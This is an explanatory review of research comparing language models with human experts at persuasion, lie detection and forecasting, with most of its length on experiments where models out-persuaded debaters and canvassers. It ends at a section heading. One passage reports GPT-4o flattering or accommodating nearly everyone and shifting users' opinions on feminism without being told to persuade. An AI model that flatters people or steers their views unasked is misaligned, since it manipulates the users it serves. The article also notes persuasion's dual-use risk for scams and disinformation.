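# How language models compare with human experts at persuasion, lie detection and forecasting

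## The three abilities, how they are scored and who the experts are

Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are AI systems that developers train first to predict text and then to converse and carry out tasks. Researchers have compared these models with human experts at changing people's minds, telling lies from truths and predicting events.

The results differ across the three abilities. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that models changed people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did in typed conversation. Models now forecast about as well as superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 post *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The forecasting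 company Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores in that comparison date from 2024. In a separate contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, professionals finished ahead of the bots in summer 2026, but Wilson could not distinguish their lead from luck (*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026).

There has been no comparable progress in lie detection. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 years of software that looks for lies in text and found that large language models had not made it more accurate. Human professionals are also poor at detecting lies.

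All three abilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used for harm as easily as for good. Hackenburg's team points out that cheap, skilled persuasion could help a small charity compete with richer rivals, but could also help scammers and disinformation campaigns that used to be short of human workers. Forecasts help governments prepare for an epidemic, and better forecasts also make money for whoever has them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, repeats one founder's account of turning $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. A reliable lie detector could clear an innocent suspect, but a fraudster could also use it to test cover stories until one passed.

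### Scoring persuasion

The persuadee, the person to be persuaded, first rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The persuadee is then randomly assigned to talk with a human persuader, a model instructed to persuade, or a model that chats about a neutral subject. After the conversation, the persuadee rates the same statement again. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, each rating was the average of three questions, a typical conversation on a political issue lasted 14 minutes, and the persuadees were not told whether they were typing to a person or a machine.

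Random assignment matters because people who choose to talk to a chatbot might be easier to persuade than people who avoid one. Assigning people at random evens out such differences as the groups grow.

The neutral chat, or control conversation, measures how much ratings drift without persuasion. People read the statement more carefully the second time, or just put the slider somewhere else. In an invented example, three groups start with an average agreement of 50. The average is 51 after a neutral chat, 58 after a conversation with a debater and 63 after a conversation with a model. The debater's effect is 58 − 51 = 7 percentage points (pp), the model's is 12 pp, and the model leads by 5 pp. Real analyses also adjust for each persuadee's starting point and for the issue, but the result means the same thing. When the outcome is how much of a £1 bonus people donate, 1 pp is an extra penny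 per person on average.

An effect of 12 percentage points is also an average. Everyone may have moved 12 points, or a quarter of the people may have moved 48 and the rest not at all. Subtracting the control group's change doesn't remove the effect of politeness. People may raise their rating to please an earnest advocate after talking for 15 minutes, while the control group's casual chat creates no such pressure. Politeness is a bigger problem for measuring the absolute size of an effect than for comparing two persuaders, since it raises both their scores.

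Persuaders are scored on how much they change people's views, whether or not their claims are true. To score lie detection or forecasting, however, researchers need a right answer to compare each judgment with.

### Scoring lie detection

In a lie-detection experiment, some speakers tell the truth and others lie. Judges watch, hear or read the speakers' statements and label each one true or false. The researcher then checks their answers against the ground truth, which is independent knowledge of which statements were lies.

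Lie detection studies vary in how reliably they establish the ground truth, meaning whether the speaker actually lied. In the best case, anyone can check the statement, for instance because the speaker is describing a video that the researchers also have. More often, researchers tell a speaker to lie and trust that the speaker did so, although honest speakers embellish and liars borrow from real memories. In some datasets, the lie is inferred from a court's decision. The weakest datasets rely on somebody's impression that the speaker was lying, which is close to circular when the ability being tested is forming such impressions. Only 36 of the 289 reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed had fully checkable ground truth.

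The standard reference for unaided human judges of lies is *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of earlier studies, that combined 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. The judges had no polygraph or special training and were judging strangers, typically from a statement lasting under a minute. In most samples exactly half the statements were lies, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The judges were right about 54% of the time.

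Single studies sometimes report accuracy of about 70% and tend to describe it as a breakthrough. Bond and DePaulo attribute those results to chance, because the extreme figures come from studies with few judgments. One of the largest studies in their collection, with 10,304 judgments, found an accuracy of 54.3%.

The average combines 61% accuracy on truths with just under 48% on lies. People did better on truths because they called about 56% of all statements true, when only half were. The tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are is called truth bias, and the opposite tendency is lie bias. Someone who called every statement true would still score 50% overall despite missing every lie, so accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies have to be considered separately.

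In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) draw on truth-default theory to explain why people lean toward belief. According to this theory, most people are honest most of the time and a few prolific liars tell many of the lies, so listeners assume honesty until something makes them suspicious. Bond and DePaulo stress that disbelief is socially awkward, because calling a statement a lie means calling the speaker a liar. Some of their evidence fits this explanation well. Judges who were themselves talking with the speaker called 65% of statements true, compared with 56% for judges who watched the speaker talk to someone else. The speakers also contributed to the lean toward belief by trying to look honest.

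Truth bias makes the base rate important. The base rate is how common something is in the group under judgment, here the share of speakers who are lying. Laboratories usually set it at half, and few real settings are like that. Take 1,000 speakers of whom 100 are lying, and a judge with the average accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found. The judge catches about 48 of the liars and wrongly accuses about 348 of the 900 honest speakers. Overall accuracy rises to 60%, yet only 12% of the accusations are right. Somebody who believed all 1,000 would score 90% and catch no one. If 900 of the 1,000 were lying, the same judge would fall to 49%. (The sums assume that judges don't become more suspicious where lying is common, which they may well do.)

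Bond and DePaulo argue that people have some ability to detect lies. Lies look less honest to judges than truths do, by about 0.4 standard deviations, which is a larger effect than most in social psychology. That is a respectable finding about people in general, but it is of very little use to an officer facing one suspect.

### Scoring forecasts

A forecast in these studies is a probability attached to a question that will have a definite answer by a set date. One question from the tournament that produced the superforecasters was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012.

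Forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) define in *ForecastBench* as (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. The forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who knows nothing and answers 0.5 to every question scores exactly 0.25.

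Here is what several possible answers cost when the true chance of the event is 80%:

| Forecast | Cost if it happens | Cost if it doesn't | Average cost at a true chance of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The honest answer has the lowest average cost, and this holds for any probability. If the true chance is *p*, the expected cost of forecasting *f* is

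*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The term (*f* − *p*)² is zero when *f* equals *p*, so a forecaster who wants a good score should report exactly the probability they believe, without exaggerating or understating their confidence.

The remainder, *p*(1 − *p*), is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. Someone who knew the exact chance of every event would still average 0.16 on questions like the one in the table, and 0.25 on coin flips. A Brier score therefore depends heavily on how hard the questions were, and an average of 0.10 on one set may reflect less skill than 0.15 on another. A comparison between people and models is sound only if both answered the same questions with access to the same information.

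### Who counts as an expert

Forecasting has the most demanding definition of an expert, because the label now rests on measured results rather than credentials. In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock published a study of about 29,000 predictions about world affairs, made by 284 people with credentials in their subjects. They were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) adds that the experts had little reason to do their best, because the study promised them anonymity and had no public winners or losers. People who cite the study often leave this out.

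From 2011 to 2013, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a competition among five research programs to produce the most accurate probabilities on questions about world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. The team started with more than 2,000 volunteers, who needed a bachelor's degree but no expertise in geopolitics. After a year of scored questions, it put the top 2% (60 people) into five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters.

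If the 60 had merely been lucky, their scores should have moved back toward the average in the second year. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that they did not. The paper uses a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so its figures are halved here to match the scale above. Superforecasters averaged about 0.13 in the first week after a question opened and 0.04 in its last week. Untrained volunteers working alone averaged 0.23 and 0.13, so in the first week they did barely better than someone answering 0.5 every time. Forecasters could choose their questions, which might have improved some of their scores, but the superforecasters were also well ahead after the researchers standardized the scores within each question.

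It is less clear how much of this was talent, because the superforecasters also worked together and had a flattering title to live up to. Tetlock and colleagues say they do not know how well the same people would have done without the label. This hardly matters for a comparison with models, because the accuracy is real whatever its cause, and other people can find forecasters this accurate again. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) suggest starting with thousands of forecasters, asking 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%. Metaculus likewise chooses its paid Pro Forecasters on their past record.

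Forecasters with a strong track record don't always outperform experts on the subject. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 near-term questions in a tournament about catastrophic risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

In lie detection research, people count as experts because of their jobs. Bond and DePaulo counted 2,842 experts in the studies they collected, including police officers, judges, customs officials, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. Criminals were also included, on the reasoning that they know about lying. In 20 comparisons where experts and non-experts judged the same statements, the two groups were almost equally accurate, with the non-experts very slightly ahead. Across the literature as a whole, experts were somewhat more suspicious,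 judging 52% of statements true against 56% for everyone else, but this did not make them more accurate.

Bond and DePaulo report that detection rates stay within a few points of 50% even in studies of murderers' lies and of deceit during criminal interrogations. Researchers ran such studies to address the objection that students lying for an experiment have much less to lose than a real suspect. Bond and DePaulo take more seriously the objection that people outside the laboratory mostly discover lies days or weeks later, through physical evidence or a third party, which the experiments don't allow. The finding is therefore about judging a stranger's words and manner on the spot, and a good investigator may still be good at uncovering lies in other ways.

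A tournament probably couldn't pick out super lie detectors the way one picked out superforecasters. In a follow-up analysis described in Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo found that individuals differed little in their ability to detect lies. The best scores, around 75%, were no higher than the luckiest people in a group that size would get by guessing.

Outperforming experts is therefore a high standard in forecasting but a low one in lie detection. Researchers picked superforecasters from thousands of people for being good at forecasting. To outscore police officers at spotting lies, a model may need no more than 56% accuracy.

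Persuasion falls somewhere between the other two abilities. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers. These are serious credentials and probably have something to do with changing minds. But debaters win titles by impressing adjudicators, and neither group was chosen for a measured effect on strangers' attitudes in a typed chat. The researchers chose another group by that measure, running a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 members of the public and inviting roughly the top tenth. They also acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than anyone they tested.

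## Language models against champion debaters and professional canvassers

An early comparison between a language model and professional persuaders used single written messages. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role‑playing large language models and human experts*, asked eight US political consultants to argue for and against three statements: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. The consultants wrote 18 messages of under 200 words, three for each side of each issue, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote messages of about the same length. In late 2023 the researchers showed participants one message per issue, while a control group saw none. The 4,955 participants, split almost evenly between Republicans and Democrats, then rated their support for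 the statements.

GPT-4's messages beat the consultants' by 3.0 percentage points when both argued for the statements and by 2.4 points when both argued against them. The lead came from conservative arguments. GPT-4 was 6.3 points more persuasive against vaccine mandates and 4.1 points more persuasive in claiming that elections are rigged. The researchers found no clear difference on the liberal side of each issue. All eight consultants were Democrats, because the team had trouble recruiting conservatives, so GPT-4's lead was over Democrats writing conservative arguments.

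Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues considered whether the consultants had tried less hard with arguments they disliked. The consultants' messages were about equally long on both sides, but length is weak evidence of effort. The task may also have been unfamiliar, since people in their job may be more used to slogans and speeches, and may work on a text in groups for weeks. With only three messages per position, one weak message could have substantially lowered the consultants' average. The experiment also tested whether GPT-4 would be more persuasive if it posed as a partisan of the reader's own party, and on the whole it was not.

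*This House Debates AI* tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns each against 20 experienced debaters. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who had taken part. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. Raters can admire a case without believing it, though, so the result is better evidence of debating skill than of persuasiveness.

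Models are considerably more persuasive in a conversation than in a single message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier experiment with the same lead author as the consultants study, compared the two among UK adults. Conversation moved people 2.9 pp (41%) further with GPT-4o and 3.6 pp (52%) further with GPT-4.5. Those percentages imply that a message moved people by about 7 pp and a conversation by about 10. A stronger test of models against human experts would let both converse with the people they were trying to persuade.

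### A live contest over ten policy issues

Hackenburg and colleagues ran that test between October 2025 and May 2026, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. Three experiments covered ten stances on UK policy, and the last was about giving to charity. A website paired each persuadee with a random partner when they arrived. The human persuaders had to be online at the same time as the persuadees, so the researchers opened the site for a set four-hour window each day.

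Persuader and persuadee took strict turns, up to ten in total, and the persuadee could leave after the second. The median policy conversation had six turns. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop human persuaders from passing off a chatbot's text as their own. Human persuaders also couldn't type while waiting for a reply, so they couldn't draft their next message in advance.

The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. In the policy conversations, the researchers instructed every model to persuade by providing information, because that strategy had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*.

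The human groups had very different amounts of preparation. Random laypeople were users of Prolific, a site that pays people to participate in research. Selected laypeople had qualified through the researchers' four-round persuasion tournament. This also gave them practice, but the only feedback they received was whether they had advanced. The debaters each had about five practice conversations with real persuadees, totalling about an hour and a half, but didn't learn how persuasive they had been. The canvassers received the issues a week ahead and competed for the same prizes as the selected laypeople. They earned £140 an hour, while persuadees earned about £12. Across the experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues let experts choose issues and research them in advance, and offered cash bonuses of £1,000.

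| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 8.2 pp |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 pp |

The models beat every group. Their lead over the canvassers has a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data well) of 4.3 to 7.5 percentage points. In a second analysis, which compares the debaters only with the models from their own experiment, the models lead by 6.0 points, which is within that range. The apparent edge of the debaters over the canvassers is therefore little evidence that debaters are more persuasive.

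In the first two experiments, the models moved opinions by an average of 13.9 pp relative to the control chat. Subtracting the models' leads over each human group leaves roughly 6 pp for random laypeople, who were recruited from a website, and 8 or 9 pp for the debaters. The canvassers, with careers of some 10,000 conversations, moved opinions by 6.9 pp in their own experiment. By this rough comparison, they had an advantage of about 1 pp over the laypeople. The small gap may reflect the setting more than the value of the experience, since canvassers don't normally work by typing.

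The gap looks larger among people who opposed the stance at the start. The models converted 48% of them, while the human groups converted 24% to 34%.

The researchers also looked for individuals who beat the models, since an average can hide a few brilliant ones, and found nobody who reliably did. But the 56 debaters had only 1,030 conversations between them, or about 18 each, which is too few to measure one person's ability precisely. Stronger evidence is that persuaders within a group differ little once chance is removed, with an estimated standard deviation of only 0.7 pp. The researchers based this estimate on all the groups together because they detected no differences among the debaters alone. A debater would have to be more than six standard deviations above the group's average to make up a gap of 4.6 pp. Typed persuasion looks more like lie detection than forecasting in how little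 individuals differ.

Several other explanations for the models' lead don't hold up well. Tiredness probably wasn't the cause, because human persuaders often held several conversations back to back and got no worse as they went along. Many persuadees took part more than once and might have learned how the study worked, but the models also led in first conversations. In the first two experiments, persuadees with a human partner were somewhat more likely to drop out before giving a final rating, but the models still led when the researchers assumed an unfavorable pattern of dropouts. Coaching the debaters didn't close the gap either, although coached debaters matched models that the researchers had limited to human speed and message length.

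### Asking for real money

Reporting agreement on a slider takes little effort, and someone who agrees more with a cause may still do nothing about it. In earlier work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, models' effects on attitudes and on actions could be uncorrelated. Information-dense conversations, which do well at changing attitudes, were less effective at getting people to take political action. The fourth experiment therefore measured donations.

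The researchers chose Save the Children as the cause, which suited the professional canvassers because the firm that supplied them, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked with one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with a model making neutral conversation. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After the conversation, which typically lasted ten minutes, the participant decided how much of a £1 study bonus to donate.

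People who had talked with Claude gave 21.3 pp more of the bonus than the control group (interval 16.6 to 26.0 pp), or about 21 pence more. Those who had talked with canvassers gave 6.6 pp more than the control group (interval 1.5 to 11.6 pp), or about 7 pence more. The share of people who gave something was 6 pp higher with Claude, and those who gave also made larger gifts.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the model as more than three times as effective. That ratio is unreliable because its denominator is a small effect with a wide margin of error. The direct difference of 14.7 percentage points (interval 11.3 to 18.1) is a more reliable basis for comparing the two.

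Persuadees also rated Claude above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how the conversation had affected them. The questions covered seven ways a conversation might lead to a donation, including emotion, anticipated regret and making a concrete plan to give. The ratings are weak evidence of which of these mattered because, as the researchers point out, people who feel convinced may give their partner high marks for everything.

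In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that the paper substantially overstates the donation result, since the canvassers were asking for fractions of a pound. The objection is a good one, because AppcoUK's donors gave an average of about £36.50 each, whereas the people being persuaded in the study were deciding what to do with a small bonus. Someone may give away 60 pence of a bonus and still refuse to set up a monthly payment. The experiment does show that the models' advantage extends beyond questionnaire answers, but it offers little guidance about large or recurring gifts, which Hackenburg and colleagues list, along with votes, among the outcomes that still need testing.

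### How much of the effect lasted

In September 2026 the researchers contacted all the persuadees again. A total of 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated the same stances five to ten months after their conversations, with a median gap of ten months.

| Effect relative to control | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 0.4 to 3.3 pp |
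| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | −1.1 to 1.9 pp |
| Models' lead | 5.6 pp | 1.5 pp | 0.5 to 2.4 pp |

Most of the persuasion had worn off. The models kept 14% of their initial effect and the human persuaders kept 5%, though the interval for the humans is wide enough that they could have kept about a quarter. Only the models still had a detectable effect, but they started with a larger one and could lose more of it before it became undetectable, so this is not good evidence that their persuasion lasts longer.

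Hackenburg and colleagues saw no sign that the models' effects faded faster than the humans'. They might have been expected to, because the models' long messages arrived almost instantly and may have left readers little chance to think of counterarguments, and opinions formed with less thought tend not to last as long.

The donation effect did not show up again when the persuadees in the charity experiment received another £1 bonus and another chance to donate, about four and a half months after their conversations. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. The difference between the two was 1.4 pp, with an interval of −2.2 to 5.0 pp, so a large lasting advantage for Claude is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

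More of the effect lasted in studies with shorter follow-ups. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month. Linch also cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction persisted two months later. That experiment had no human persuaders for comparison. The two political studies suggest that around two-fifths of the effect remains after a month and around a seventh after most of a year, although the studies used different models and participants.

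The follow-up also helps separate persuasion from politeness. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattention or by participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. This is convincing for the 1.9 pp that lasted, but it doesn't show how much of the other 11 pp was a sincere change of mind that faded and how much was conversational politeness that would have disappeared by the next morning.

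If a single conversation has a lasting effect of less than two points, its practical importance depends a lot on whether the effect grows with repetition. People may talk with the same chatbot hundreds of times. Later conversations might add to the effect of the first or achieve little more, and the experiments were not designed to show which.

### Speech and face-to-face conversation

All the contests between models and people described so far took place in writing, which could put canvassers at a particular disadvantage. On a doorstep, a canvasser can hear hesitation, see that an argument has annoyed somebody and change course. Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which canvassers durably shifted political attitudes through long personal conversations. In the typed contest, the human persuaders' effects were no longer detectable at the follow-up. The issues and methods differed,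 so the comparison is loose, but we would expect this result if typing kept canvassers from using some of their skills.

Hackenburg and colleagues also cite two well-powered studies that suggest otherwise. One found that political video was only slightly more persuasive than text. The other found that adding skilled, nonjudgmental listening to a video conversation did not make it more persuasive. Neither study settles the matter, because a recorded video can't respond to its viewer, and the listening study tested one technique within video conversations rather than comparing video with text.

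Campaign advertisements are another imperfect comparison. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive. An advertisement makes the same case to everyone, so this result is weak evidence of how the models would compare with a person speaking face to face.

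Researchers have begun to test models that speak. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, divided 616 people into four groups and asked them before and after the session whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Three groups talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The model argued that feminism had gone too far in one group, argued that it had not gone far enough in another, and had no assigned position in the third. The fourth group only recorded their own views, so the researchers could separate the model's effect from the effect of thinking about the question.

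The researchers told GPT-4o to hold its assigned position where it could, but did not tell it to persuade anyone. People's opinions still moved toward the position it defended. They moved further when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and GPT-4o also moved people in that direction when it had no assigned position. It flattered or accommodated nearly everyone, which affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with changes in their opinions.

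*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a much smaller test. Its 24 participants talked with a model in audio clips of up to 30 seconds while reading a transcript on screen. The model changed their views more than a neutral conversation did.

The two experiments show that models can persuade aloud, but neither included a human persuader, and Frantzi and colleagues say there is little evidence comparing voice-based systems with people. It is unknown whether models would beat a champion debater aloud.

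A spoken contest might be closer. In typed conversations, the models' messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, the model would need almost two minutes per message and the debater only about 20 seconds. Spoken conversations in *The AI's Poker Face* averaged about 1,310 words, counting both sides, whereas a model averaging 294 words a message would have written nearly 1,800 by itself in a typical six-turn policy chat. The models lost their lead over coached debaters when they were limited to human speed and length, so speech might have a similar effect. It might also give either side other advantages that nobody has yet measured.

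### Paid volunteers and the wider public

The most common criticism of the 2026 experiments is that the persuadees were paid volunteers who typically gave their partner 14 minutes of attention. According to Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), most research on AI persuasion likewise measures attitudes under enforced exposure. Participants in such studies have to encounter the model's argument.

The psychologist Tom Stafford expects people to resist a world full of persuasive text, partly because they are already skeptical and partly because they can decide whether to listen. His commentary on the experiments is quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026). In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly calls persuasiveness the easy part and expects the difficulty of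 getting anyone's attention to limit what models can achieve.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" and looks for effects in the 2026 US midterm elections. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% replied. Of those, 10% to 20% kept the conversation going for an hour or more. For every 1,000 voters, that means 17 replies and two or three long conversations. Even if each of the 17 had moved by 13 percentage points, the average change across the 1,000 would have been about 0.2 percentage points.

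The campaign's figure is a reason not to expect a 13-point effect in a survey to become a 13-point swing in an election. But it doesn't contradict the finding that models are more persuasive than people, because there is no matching figure for human texters, who may also have gotten few replies. A model could be much better than a canvasser at holding a conversation without being any better at getting people to reply in the first place.

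Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is weaker. Republican campaigns accounted for about 90% of reported spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that effective AI messaging should have produced a late swing toward the Republicans. But polling errors can have many other causes, and seeing an AI-generated advertisement is different from having a model answer your objections for 15 minutes.

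The cost of reaching people also limits how much a campaign would save by replacing its canvassers. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That is a saving of roughly a quarter to a half. The model's text may be almost free, but the estimate includes the cost of getting voters into the conversation.

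Linch goes further than the other critics and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. This appears to conflict with a contest in which models beat champions, partly because Linch defines persuasion more broadly. Linch includes building relationships, holding a mass audience and shaping what people pay attention to, none of which a single typed conversation tests. Linch also gives more weight to a general impression of AI's real-world influence than to experiments. That is defensible because the experiments are so contrived, but the impression is hard for anyone else to check. In the same article, Linch acknowledges that experiments might underestimate models, because research lags behind new releases and practical and ethical constraints make it hard to test everything a model can do.

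Different human opponents might also have produced a different result. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and their experiments matched strangers. Much persuasion by text happens between people who know each other, such as friends or a doctor and a patient, and the researchers cite evidence that such relationships can make messages unusually effective. The ban on pasting may have hurt the professionals too, because a campaigner can normally reuse good prepared answers without retyping them.

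The objection about attention applies most strongly to a stranger, human or machine, who contacts people uninvited. It applies less to a chatbot that someone has opened to ask for advice, because that person is already giving it the attention a campaign would have to pay for. In the feminism experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, GPT-4o shifted opinions even when it had no position to defend, but those participants were also paid, so the result can't establish what happens in ordinary use.

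## Why the models persuade more than people do

The best evidence on why the models won comes from the second of four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which had coached debaters and models limited to human speed and message length.

Forty-three of the 56 debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. A purpose-built tool let them chat with the model that had beaten them and read its prompt. They could also reread their old conversations, see how much each one had changed the persuadee's views, and check what the model would have written in their place. Afterwards they argued the same issues again for the same prizes.

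The coaching made the debaters' messages about ten words (19%) longer and led them to make 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 percentage point, with an interval of −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. The models still led by 4.1 points. Eight hours may be too short, since people have improved at board games after exposure to AI that plays better than any human. But even debaters who learned exactly what the model would write would still be limited by how fast they can type.

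### Slowing the models down

The researchers suspected that the models were more persuasive than people because they could write more and write faster, so they gave some models human limits. To limit speed, the software waited about 92 seconds before sending each reply, close to the human debaters' average, and varied the wait at random.

Length was harder, because models follow a word limit only loosely. Some kept writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, chosen to bring its average over the whole experiment to the debaters' average:

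*target* = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of planned conversations already held. Suppose *E* is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its target for the rest is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / (1 − 0.4) = 27 / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring its final average to 51. The method matches only the averages, so a model's messages could still be too long in the first week and too short in the last.

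The constrained models averaged 55 words a message, against 59 for the coached debaters and 294 for the unconstrained models. They were as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 pp, with an interval of −1.7 to 1.6). The limits had reduced their persuasive effect by 4.2 pp. Conversations with constrained and unconstrained models lasted about equally long (6.4 and 6.5 turns), so the reduction doesn't come from people getting bored and leaving early.

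The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which of them mattered. The researchers could have separated the two by having the model send 294 words after a minute and a half, or 55 words immediately, but they tested neither. Longer messages also contain more of almost everything, including facts, examples, answers to objections and polite acknowledgments.

### Counting the claims

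Hackenburg and colleagues think the models persuade more because of the facts they present. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation, and found about 37 for the unconstrained models and 12 for the constrained ones.

The persuadees' ratings of their partners support this explanation. People who talked with a constrained model rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood were only six or seven points lower. They also rated the constrained models as more human, so the limits did not simply make the models less pleasant to talk to.

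Persuasiveness also rose with claim density across 13 conditions, each a group of people or a version of a model. Claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in their average effects. Claims predicted persuasion better than word count did, and after adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers no longer found a clear difference between models and people. Confident wording did not explain the models' lead.

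The R² of 0.89 is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only 13 averages. The groups that made more claims may also have been better informed or better writers, and the correlation can't separate the effects of those advantages from the effect of the claims. The fit was just as good among the human groups alone, but there were only four of them.

Claim density also doesn't explain why the coached debaters did as well as the constrained models. The debaters' 54% increase amounted to about 1.6 claims, which implies that they made only four or five per conversation even after coaching. The constrained models made about 12. If going from 37 claims to 12 made the models 4.2 pp less persuasive, a similar proportional drop from 12 to four or five should have left the debaters three or four points behind. Perhaps people persuade more with each claim, or perhaps models are bad at writing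 50-word messages for some other reason. Claim density probably still explains a good part of the models' lead.

It is also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little persuasive force, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims.

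### Taking the facts away

Experiments that keep a model from using facts are better evidence of cause and effect. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had a model argue against it. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, it still called the theory false, and it told more stories and made more appeals to empathy, but belief fell by only 3.8 points.

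Most of the other changes the researchers tried made no detectable difference. Belief fell about as much when they presented the exchange as a debate or warned people that the AI would try to change their minds. A single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

One result from Costello and colleagues seems to count against claim density as the explanation. When they told the model to be brief, it used half as many words and made a third fewer claims (about 18 instead of 26), yet belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than with the longer version. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, and making a third fewer claims might be expected to reduce the effect by only one or two. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how many facts are needed, though it is good evidence that facts matter.

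Facts also mattered in conversations about real elections. Science in Poland, a news service, reports that stopping chatbots from citing facts cut their effect on Polish voters by 78% in 2025. In Canada the effect fell by more than half.

Deference to a machine that seems neutral or knowledgeable can't be the main reason for the models' results in the contests with debaters, because nobody told the persuadees what they were talking to. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested this explanation directly with 955 participants. The researchers introduced the same model to some people as an AI tool and to others as a human expert, and found no significant difference in how much their beliefs changed.

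### Bigger models, better prompts and personal details

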